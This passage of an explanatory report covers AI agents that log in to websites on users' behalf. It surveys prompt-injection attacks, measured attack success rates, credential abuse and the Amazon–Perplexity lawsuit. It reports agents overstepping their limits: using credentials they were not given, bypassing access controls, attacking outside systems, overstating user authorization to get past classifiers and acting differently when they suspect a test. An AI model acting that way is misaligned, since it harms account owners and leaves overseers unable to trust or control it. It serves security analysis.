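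Kokatsu points out that an attacker could use this to imitate any site's login screen, and that the user could not tell it was fake. Operator kept passwords away from the model by handing control to the user, but here it would have asked her to type her password into the attacker's page. Kokatsu also found a way for a website to recognize Operator's browser, so an attacker could show the hostile version of a page only to the agent. A suspicious user who opened the same address in her own browser would see nothing wrong.

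These products have changed a great deal since then. In a more recent test, which used a business application rather than the open web, the security company Reco planted a false internal note in a customer record in Salesforce's sales software, where an agent running Anthropic's Fable model would read it. The agent's standing instructions told it to treat the contents of records as data, never follow instructions found there and flag any it found. It followed the note anyway and searched for another company's deals, explaining that it wanted to avoid a conflict with an existing deal. This is a single case from a company that sells protection against such problems, but it is relevant to the invoice task because accounting records are also full of text written by outsiders.

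### How often attacks succeed

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible. To measure how often attacks work, testers place them in simulated tasks and count how many times the agent does what the attacker wants. They usually publish both the share of all attempts that succeed (the rate per attempt) and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds (the rate per scenario). The rate per scenario rises as the attacker gets more tries.

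In January 2025 OpenAI tested Operator's model on 31 scenarios in which attacks had succeeded against earlier versions. Without any protection, the attacks succeeded in 62 percent of the scenarios. Instructions in the prompt lowered this to 47 percent, and the rate for the final model, which OpenAI had made more resistant, was 23 percent. OpenAI reviewed the remaining cases and considered only one truly concerning.

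A separate monitor watched Operator's screen and paused the agent if it suspected an injection. It caught 99 percent of 77 attempts collected from earlier security tests. A day earlier, it had caught only 79 percent. OpenAI updated the monitor after testers discovered new attacks, and presents the improvement as evidence of how quickly the company can respond. The monitor also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. A monthly invoice run through a dozen portals could easily produce 300 screens, so the monitor might pause it needlessly about once a month.

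Anthropic has published attack success rates for several models. In a test of its Chrome extension, an automated attacker tried and combined known techniques, making 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4 percent with improved safeguards. The next model, Opus 4.6, was released in February 2026 and did much worse in a different test. When it worked through a graphical interface, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded, VentureBeat reported. With 200 attempts, the attacker's success rate reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. The success rate in one setting can therefore differ greatly from the rate in another.

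For its later models, Anthropic tested browser use inside Claude Cowork. Professional testers wrote the attacks, the model was certain to encounter them, and a program checked whether each had worked. The attacker had ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic used 129 scenarios for Opus 5's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), published in July 2026. It used 110 for the September card for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2.

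Each test compares the model without safeguards to the model in auto mode, which adds two safeguards that an attack must both get past. Probes inspect incoming content for anything that looks like an injected instruction, and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) blocks dangerous actions.

| Model | Test | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
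|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Fable 5 | September 2026 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | September 2026 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | September 2026 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

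All the rates are for models that reason before acting, which Anthropic calls thinking. The safeguards make a larger difference than the choice of model. Without them, Mythos 5 was almost as easy to fool as Opus 4.8, but no attack succeeded against Mythos 5 in auto mode. Among the unprotected models, Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks in both tests, although it was not the newest.

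Cowork always runs the probes, even outside auto mode, so the unprotected rates apply to the models alone, not to Cowork. A developer who builds an invoice agent on the API cannot assume the auto-mode rates, because Anthropic measured them with a classifier that checks actions inside its own products. The developer's harness would need an equivalent classifier.

A model other than the one named in the product sometimes reads the hostile page. When a safety filter for topics such as cybersecurity flags a request, an older model answers in place of Fable 5.1. This happened in about 16 percent of the attempts in the browser test, including 21 of the 29 that succeeded. Opus 4.8 was the replacement in 20 of those 21. By a rough calculation, attacks succeeded about one time in six when Opus 4.8 took over and less than one time in a hundred when Fable 5.1 answered throughout. Anthropic checked the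 successful attacks by hand and judged that all of them involved low-severity scenarios.

Anthropic also tests agents that operate a whole desktop. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan gets 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and refines its attacks as it goes. In September, it succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07 percent) against Fable 5.1, and the rate was the same with and without the probes.

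The September card also corrects an error by Gray Swan, which had labelled some runs as "without thinking" although the models had been thinking. In July, Opus 5 had appeared equally robust with or without thinking. In the corrected test, its attack success rate was 0.18 percent with thinking and 3.57 percent without. A developer who turns thinking off to save time or money may make the agent much easier to hijack.

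Gray Swan runs a broader comparison across companies, developed with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The version in the September card has 37 scenarios covering coding, the use of software tools and work through a graphical interface. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions because they had worked against several models. A single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 percent of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0 percent. The success rate was highest for graphical interfaces, at 4.1 percent after 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent.

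In the July version, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came before OpenAI's current GPT-6 models, succeeded 3.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 20.0 percent with 15. Anthropic published the ranking, but the comparison is not obviously biased in Claude's favor. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards. Anthropic left out models that the competitions had targeted directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse.

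### Many runs and attackers who adapt

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the attacker has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 63 percent chance in 1,000. Only runs that encounter an attack count towards *n*, and most invoice runs will encounter none. How much money is at stake depends on how often runs encounter an attack and on what the agent can do.

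An attacker can put a single text on a public page or in a mass email and reach many agents without choosing a victim. If 10,000 signed-in agents read an attack that works one time in 1,000, the attacker compromises about ten accounts. The roughly 9,990 failures do the attacker almost no harm unless they alert somebody.

Real attempts are not independent, however, as the formula assumes. If they were, Opus 4.6's rate of 17.8 percent per attempt would give an attacker a 98 percent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6 percent, so every attempt must have failed in some scenarios. Fable 5.1's browser results are just as uneven. All 29 successes came in ten scenarios, where nearly a third of attempts worked, and every attempt failed in the other 100. The average of 2.64 percent therefore describes neither group, and an attacker who finds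 one of the ten vulnerable scenarios can expect to succeed there repeatedly.

In auto mode, none of 1,100 attack attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.27 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Repeated attempts at the same scenario provide less information than attempts at new ones, so the real uncertainty is greater.

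A larger problem is that a determined attacker may use different attacks from the ones tested. For the September browser test, Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then used them on later models, without tuning them to Fable 5.1. An attacker with a subscription could tune an attack to Fable 5.1 by testing versions on their own account, hundreds of times if necessary, until one works, and then send it to the victim once.

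Anthropic argues that its automated tests give the attacker advantages that real attackers usually lack. The test attacker practises on the scenarios used for scoring and gets many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually does not know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. The argument is stronger for a firm's private invoice agent, which outsiders cannot examine, than for a consumer product that anyone can buy. The risk of detection also depends on somebody looking for failed attempts.

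Anthropic's September card reports how much a better attacker raised the success rate of attacks on the same models. Gray Swan trained a new version of its automated attacker for longer and on a wider range of attacks, then ran both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, the old version succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts and the new one in 90.93 percent. Against Fable 5.1, the rate rose from 9.26 to 56.87 percent, although every success came when the older stand-in model had answered. These were coding tasks, so the results may not carry over to a browser.

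When the July results came out, The Decoder contrasted Opus 5's perfect score in the browser test with OpenAI's December 2025 admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The September test helps reconcile the two. Safeguards now stop nearly all the attacks that testers already have, but a newly trained attacker can find more. Anthropic's probes reduced the new attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93 to 18.21 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

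## How could automated logins be misused, by people or by the agent itself?

An attacker can use prompt injection to turn an agent against its user. The user may also misuse the agent, for instance by giving it a stolen password. Even when nobody intends any harm, an agent can exceed its authority by using a credential it came across while trying to finish a task.

### Stolen passwords and fake accounts

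Many people use the same password on several websites, so criminals take usernames and passwords leaked from one site and try them on others. This is called credential stuffing. Most attempts fail, so it is profitable only if each attempt costs almost nothing. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 414,210 credential-stuffing visits to a single online marketplace. If one in a thousand had succeeded, the attackers would have gotten into about 414 accounts.

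The visits came from bots posing as AI agents, perhaps because some websites have begun to let agents in. The visits are therefore evidence that attackers exploit this tolerance, not that AI agents do the credential stuffing. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a scanner that similarly posed as 32 AI bots, including those OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect web pages, while it searched websites for exposed credentials and private keys.

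Automated logins could also be misused to open accounts in bulk. Someone who controls hundreds of accounts can send spam, post fake reviews or come back after a ban. Agents have been able to fill in registration forms since at least January 2025, when OpenAI tested whether Operator's model could register with a cloud computing company and start a rented machine. It succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in eight of ten with more detailed instructions. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could acquire resources for itself, but a fraudster would need the same ability.

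Impersonation includes opening an account in someone else's name and writing to people from someone else's account. OpenAI's rules for Operator banned impersonating others without their consent or a legal right. They also banned misleading people about the extent to which they were dealing with an agent.

The hardest misuse to detect may involve only one account. A bookkeeper who has left the firm may still remember the suppliers' passwords. She could ask an agent to download the invoices in the same words she used when it was her job.

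Confirmation prompts do not help with any of this. They protect users from an agent's mistakes, but a dishonest user will simply agree.

### Telling an owner from an impostor

The provider knows who its customer is, but it usually doesn't know who owns the account at the supplier's portal. A correct password doesn't prove that the customer is allowed to use the account, because the password could be stolen. Requiring the customer's name to match the name on the account would turn away many honest users, such as a bookkeeper who legitimately uses a login in her employer's name or an assistant who uses a manager's.

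Unlike the provider, the portal can compare a login with the account owner's usual device, location and working hours. A cloud browser removes much of that information, because the owner's agent and an impostor's agent both connect from the provider's computers. The provider knows who is instructing the agent but not whose account it is, while the portal knows only the account's owner. The signatures that OpenAI adds to its cloud browser's requests identify the browser but not the person using it.

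Websites often can't tell that a visitor is an agent. Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, found that 97.7 percent of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026 had no verified identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). More than 65 percent of its customers encountered agents at protected steps such as logins, registrations and checkouts. The share may be lower for websites in general, because companies that buy fraud protection probably attract more automated traffic than most. Pogorelec also describes a genuine agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. A website that trusts what visitors claim to be will admit some attackers and overlook some agents.

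US banks have already detected AI agents they had not vetted accessing customers' accounts (Hale, 2026, *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*). A customer may have authorized such an agent, for example to check a balance, but a thief's agent could behave in exactly the same way.

The model can refuse a request that reveals a harmful purpose, such as one that includes a thousand user names and passwords. In OpenAI's internal tests, Operator refused 97 percent of requests for illicit activities and all requests to search for sensitive personal data. But a request to download invoices with a stolen password may contain no sign that the password was stolen.

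Models may also refuse harmful requests less reliably when they operate a screen. Anthropic found in tests of Opus 4.6 that some kinds of misuse were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions", The Decoder reports. Opus 4.5 had produced similar results. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in graphical interfaces.

A newer model can be less strict than an older one. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorization that it cannot verify. A model usually cannot verify a user's claim that an account belongs to their employer. A model that rejected every such claim would be useless for the invoice task, so some risk of accepting false ones is unavoidable.

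Volume is a more reliable signal. When OpenAI opened Operator's model to developers, it expanded its monitoring to detect large-scale misuse and suspicious patterns. A bookkeeper might plausibly log into twelve suppliers' portals, but not into 12,000 accounts at the same portal. Such monitoring can catch credential stuffing, but it would probably miss the former bookkeeper.

### Why account creation and CAPTCHAs have tighter rules

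Logging in to 1,000 accounts takes 1,000 working passwords. Registration has no such limit, because each run creates a new account. Registration also usually requires stating who the user is and accepting legal terms. Google's API has separate safety categories for creating accounts and accepting terms, so a single sign-up form can fall under both.

A strict rule on registration also inconveniences honest users less than a strict rule on logging in would. The firm signs in to its suppliers' portals every month but may need an account with a new supplier only a few times a year. This could explain why Anthropic lets Claude in Chrome work in existing accounts but not create new ones.

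An agent that solves a CAPTCHA passes for a person, even if its user is honest. Websites often show CAPTCHAs at registration or after several failed logins, where bulk misuse would otherwise be easy. In its sample instruction, Google forbids the model to solve a CAPTCHA "even if you are capable", but then tells it to ask for the user's confirmation before doing so. A developer could read this as a ban or as a requirement to ask first.

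OpenAI lets an agent solve a CAPTCHA if the user agrees each time. This rule also slows misuse, because nobody can answer 10,000 approval requests by hand. The limit works only if the developer's harness actually sends each request to a person.

### Credentials the agent was not given

An agent trying to finish a task will sometimes use whatever access it can find. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did so in testing, according to a summary of Anthropic's system card by The American Bazaar, a news site. In one case, the model used another person's access token for GitHub, a service that stores code. In another, it found a token for Slack, a workplace chat service, and used it to interact with systems it was not meant to reach. It also sent emails without approval.

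Anthropic saw related behavior in Mythos Preview, which searched a computer for users' credentials. The company calls this recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. As far as Anthropic could tell, the model's only goal was to complete its assignment.

Earlier models were less able to do this. In January 2025, Operator's model could not find an access key among a computer's files in any of OpenAI's tests, even though that was its task. It was therefore unlikely to find one without being asked. The model had to work from images of the screen, and it often misread long strings of characters.

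OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more recent case. A user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret token in its settings and used it to read Slack messages as the service. Nothing in the conversation gave Astra permission to take the token.

The case comes from a simulation in which OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, kept the earlier conversation, and had Astra produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the results of Astra's actions. An automated monitor flagged 34 runs (0.063 percent) for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags (0.135 percent).

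The 34 flags cover every kind of serious overreach, and only some involve misused credentials. In another flagged run, a user wanted fake members added to a test workspace. The application blocked this, so Astra bypassed the application's access controls and created the members directly in the database. At the rate in the simulation, a company that gave Astra 10,000 similar tasks a month could expect about six serious incidents.

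With Astra, less serious flags also fell overall, from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test more often than Sol's did (in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent), and a model may behave better than usual when its reasoning identifies a possible test. This probably does not explain the whole improvement, because Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test.

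Another OpenAI test resembles an agent reaching a login page without a password. The testers placed each model in simulated office work just after it had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and recorded whether it looked for a way around it. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol did so in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the models ran without OpenAI's additional safeguards. Even so, an invoice agent with the same habit might search the firm's files for the owner's password when it can't log in to a portal.

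OpenAI also tested the models in realistic workplace applications, such as email and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran the tests with and without the default confirmation policy, which specifies when the agent should stop and ask the user.

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
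| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol far more than Astra, which was already more careful. For Astra, it reduced unauthorized transactions but made no real difference to data disclosures. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

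Explicit limits can greatly reduce how often an agent oversteps. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In some runs it asked the user for permission, received only an automated message and went ahead. That would be a serious fault in an unattended invoice task, where an automated reply may be the only one the agent gets.

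Through internal monitoring, Anthropic also found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The software that runs the agent should therefore keep its own record of what the user approved rather than rely on the model's account.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that models had left test environments and entered other organizations' systems. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

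Both companies have changed their training and monitoring. Anthropic is removing training tasks that encourage such behavior and has added tests for it. OpenAI penalizes unauthorized actions in training and, since Astra's release, has monitored all customer sessions in which Astra uses tools. OpenAI treats training as the main protection and monitoring as a backup. The monitoring may become less reliable because Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehavior than that of earlier models.

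A ban on logging in through web pages would not have prevented the Slack cases. The models used tokens, which software can send directly to a service without going through a login page. Developers can reduce this risk by not storing credentials in files or settings the agent can read unless the agent needs them.

### Would blocking logins stop attackers?

A provider can block logins in a hosted product such as a cloud browser, but attackers have other tools. Credential stuffing means entering usernames and passwords over and over, which an ordinary script does faster and more cheaply than an AI agent. A hosted agent would also leave the provider a record of every attempt, which gives professional attackers another reason to avoid it.

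Some attackers build their own agents. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who compromised the credentials using several AI agents working together. A rule in another company's browser product does not apply to software that the attacker runs. If the agents relied on a commercial model, its provider might have been able to stop them by monitoring the API, rather than by blocking login pages.

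The case for blocking agent logins is stronger when the potential attackers have less skill. A script usually works on only one website's login page, and somebody has to write it and repair it when the page changes. An agent can handle an unfamiliar page and then search the account for something worth taking. A person who subscribes to an agent and has bought a few stolen passwords, or knows a former partner's, could do this without writing any software.

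Organized criminals use mainstream AI products too. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts tied to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The criminals had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams. These schemes depend on persuading victims, so the case is only indirect evidence about automated logins. Still, the criminals chose ChatGPT when they could have used an unmonitored model, which suggests that convenience matters to them as well.

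A provider also has reasons to restrict logins even if doing so would not reduce total crime. If it hosts the browser, fraudulent logins would come from its own computers, and websites might block all of its traffic, cutting off honest customers too. The provider is also answerable for what its service does, even if a thief could have used another one.

None of these cases measures how many people a login ban deters. OpenAI's cloud browser could be a better test, because it went from refusing logins to accepting them through a sign-in form. If websites saw more account takeovers from that browser after the change, that would be evidence that the ban had worked. If they saw no increase, either the ban had deterred few people or the form deters just as many.

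The form may help against bulk misuse. A bookkeeper can sign in to a dozen portals by hand in a few minutes, but doing the same with 10,000 stolen passwords would be impractical. The form does much less against someone with a single stolen password, so the account's owner then has to rely mainly on the website's own checks, such as a second factor.

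## Whose permission does an agent need, the user's or the website's?

A bookkeeper can let an agent use her account at a supplier's portal, but the portal runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier may not want agents there. US courts have only begun to decide whose permission an agent needs. The main case so far is between Amazon and Perplexity, over Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. In August 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Perplexity on a narrow point of anti-hacking law. Websites can still forbid agents in their terms and block them by technical means.

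### The dispute over Comet

Comet runs on the user's computer, like an ordinary browser. If a user asks its assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The assistant uses the account the user is already signed in to.

Amazon's main objection was that the assistant did not identify itself. A browser normally sends each website a user-agent string, a short label that describes the browser. A label showing that an agent was active would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to use one. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards.

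According to the complaint, as quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label to get around the block. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store, and in November it sued. Perplexity responded that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing AI product, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon had launched its own AI agents in 2025.

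### What US law prohibits

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law. Congress passed it in 1984 to protect certain government and financial computers, and later extended it to computers used in interstate commerce, which covers practically any website. The CFAA is primarily a criminal law, but victims can also sue. Under the provision Amazon used, it had to show that Perplexity:

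1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorization or beyond the authorization it had,
3. and thereby obtained information
4. from a protected computer,
5. with losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon also sued under a similar California law from 1987.

An earlier case seemed to help Amazon with the second requirement. Power Ventures' website collected people's contacts from several social networks and sent promotional messages through its users' Facebook accounts. It carried on after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. According to Jones Day, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2016 that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their credentials. If the same rule applied to Perplexity, Amazon's refusal would override its customers' permission.

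In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney applied the law this way, though she had indicated in a tentative ruling that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The hours Amazon's employees had spent detecting and blocking Comet easily met the $5,000 requirement. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is pending, but it never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

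### Who "accesses" the website?

On appeal, the argument moved from authorization to access. Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested the case could be seen as one in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Under that analogy, Amazon would probably have won.

Perplexity argued that it never accessed Amazon, because the browser on the user's computer contacted Amazon and Perplexity received only screenshots from that computer. It compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without anyone concluding that Apple has accessed Amazon. It also argued that any intent behind the assistant's actions was the user's, because software has none of its own. The company cited a 2022 case in which a district court declined to hold the data firm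 BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that copied information Facebook had already sent to its users.

Amazon answered that Safari displays pages, while Comet's assistant decides what to do on them, following instructions from Perplexity's servers. Perplexity had said the assistant behaved like an efficient human shopper. BrandTotal's extension had collected data passively while people used Facebook as usual, but Comet's assistant actively navigated the store. Amazon also argued that Power Ventures had been liable for fairly routine tasks that its users had requested, so a user's request should not protect Perplexity either.

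Outside groups supported each side. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which backed Amazon, argued that bots lack authorization if they misidentify themselves to get around restrictions on password-protected websites. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and several co-signatories explained the technology to the court and stressed that Perplexity's servers never directly contact Amazon's.

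On 4 August a three-judge panel lifted the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the panel that neither earlier case was a close match. The court in Power Ventures had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and had focused its analysis on whether that access was authorized. Comet's assistant appeared to do more than BrandTotal's extension did.

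Smith therefore started from the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. That word covers people and companies, and the assistant is neither. The panel then decided that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not used the assistant as a tool to enter them. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entry by Perplexity.

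The decision depends on the finding that the user controlled the assistant. Calling the assistant a tool does not settle much, since hackers use tools too. People could reasonably disagree about the user's control, because after a shopper asks for "a good stroller under $300", the model on Perplexity's servers makes the remaining decisions.

Smith gave a second reason, the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret a truly ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity were breaking in, its users might be guilty of helping. Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for using a browser's assistant. This argument is probably the stronger part of the opinion because it does not depend on how much of the work the model does.

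The claim under California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but a court still has to decide which person caused the input.

The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which could put customers off its store. Smith considered this too abstract, partly because it was unclear how much shoppers would blame the assistant they had chosen to use. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. Perplexity argued that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that the company had since addressed them. The panel found only that Amazon's limited evidence did not justify an injunction, not that Comet was safe.

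### What the ruling leaves undecided

To get a preliminary injunction, a company must normally show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. The panel therefore ruled on Amazon's chances of winning, based on the evidence so far. Miller (2026) reports in *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* that in May, before the ruling, Chesney had set a trial date of 27 September 2027.

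Smith limited the ruling in several other ways. The panel did not decide whether Amazon's warnings had revoked any authorization, because it ruled only on access. The rule from Power Ventures therefore still applies to companies that do access a website. The panel also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) for what the assistant does, and whether a company might, on different facts, control an agent so closely that the company itself accesses the website.

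Comet runs on the user's machine, but the ChatGPT cloud browser runs on remote computers that OpenAI provides and that contact the website directly. OpenAI therefore could not use Perplexity's argument that its own computers never reached the website, though a court could still decide that the user is the one entering, since the user gives the task and signs in. This distinction between local and cloud browsers is an inference from the panel's reasoning, and no court in the case has ruled on it. If it is right, a developer who runs the invoice agent on a rented server would have less protection than one who runs it on the bookkeeper's laptop, even if both agents click the same buttons.

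On 18 August, Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the panel had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents may enter their secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon wanted all the court's judges to consider the case and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

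Amazon then returned to the district court, where it filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers do, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. If Amazon can prove that those servers do more than the panel believed, it could revive the question of control that Smith left open. But Constantin adds that the new complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, so Amazon would not have to show that Perplexity broke into anything.

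### What a website's terms can still do

Smith noted that the ruling does not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Breaking a website's terms is a breach of contract, but it is not by itself a crime under the CFAA, as the Ninth Circuit had already held in Power Ventures. The website usually closes the account rather than suing.

Terms can restrict agents in two main ways. They may forbid automated access, or allow it only under certain conditions, as Amazon does by requiring agents to identify themselves. They may also forbid customers to share their passwords, a common rule that companies often wrote to address sharing with other people. A hand-off in which the model never receives the password might comply with the password rule but still break the rule on automated access. Typing a password into a provider's sign-in form could break both, depending on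 the wording.

The contract binds the customer, who agreed to it, but doesn't automatically bind the provider, so a website can act more easily against the bookkeeper. It can still argue that the provider encouraged its customers to break their agreements. If a supplier suspends her firm's account, the firm may be unable to order stock, which could cost far more than the agent saved.

Most suppliers have less reason than Amazon to object to agents. A supplier wants its customers to find and pay their invoices, and it probably earns nothing from advertising on the invoice page. Its portal may still forbid or block agents through standard terms or bot protection that somebody chose without thinking about them. Google's refusal of software-controlled browsers, which stopped Replit's agent, also blocks agents working for honest users. Asking each supplier for permission would remove much of the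 uncertainty for a firm that uses a dozen portals.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon can block agents without a court order. In September 2026 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove it from Muse. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a pop-up message that the agent was unauthorized and that its continued access violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to.

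Constantin lists Amazon's more specific complaints: that Meta never told Amazon Muse would visit the store, that Muse does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon also accuses Muse of collecting account data and of bypassing the personalized parts of its shopping pages, so that customers see products unrelated to their history. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

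Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, which the agent uses from secure storage. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) finds that Amazon's account partly contradicts this. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's system can store a password without showing it to the model. This protects the customer against prompt injection but still leaves an Amazon password on Meta's computers.

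Amazon's interests are also commercial. According to TechSpot, it earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, and is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well. An agent that goes straight to a product may never look at a sponsored listing. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, presents the dispute as one over who owns the customer relationship when an agent does the buying, and asks whether the big platforms will agree on rules and on how payments will work. Amazon has both security and advertising reasons to block Muse and to demand that agents identify themselves, so the block doesn't show which matters more.

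### Banks and liability for losses

Banks have a more obvious reason to distrust agents, because a customer's agent can look just like a thief's. Axios reported in October 2026 that banks flag agents' logins as suspicious. A customer whose agent is flagged may face extra verification or a temporary account lock, even though they authorized everything the agent did.

The customer may also lose some protection against fraud. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorized transfers, often to $50 if they promptly report a lost card or stolen code. But if a customer gives another person the card or password, that person's transfers generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. This is true even of transfers the customer didn't allow.

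Congress wrote these rules in the 1970s, and it is unclear how they apply to agents. If an agent is the customer's tool, as the Ninth Circuit said of Comet's assistant in a different context, a mistaken transfer looks like the customer's own. If the provider counts as a person the customer gave the password to, the exception for shared credentials may apply. The customer probably bears the loss in both cases. A victim of prompt injection would have a better argument, because the attacker caused the transfer and never had the customer's permission. These are inferences from the law's wording, and a bank could dispute any of them.

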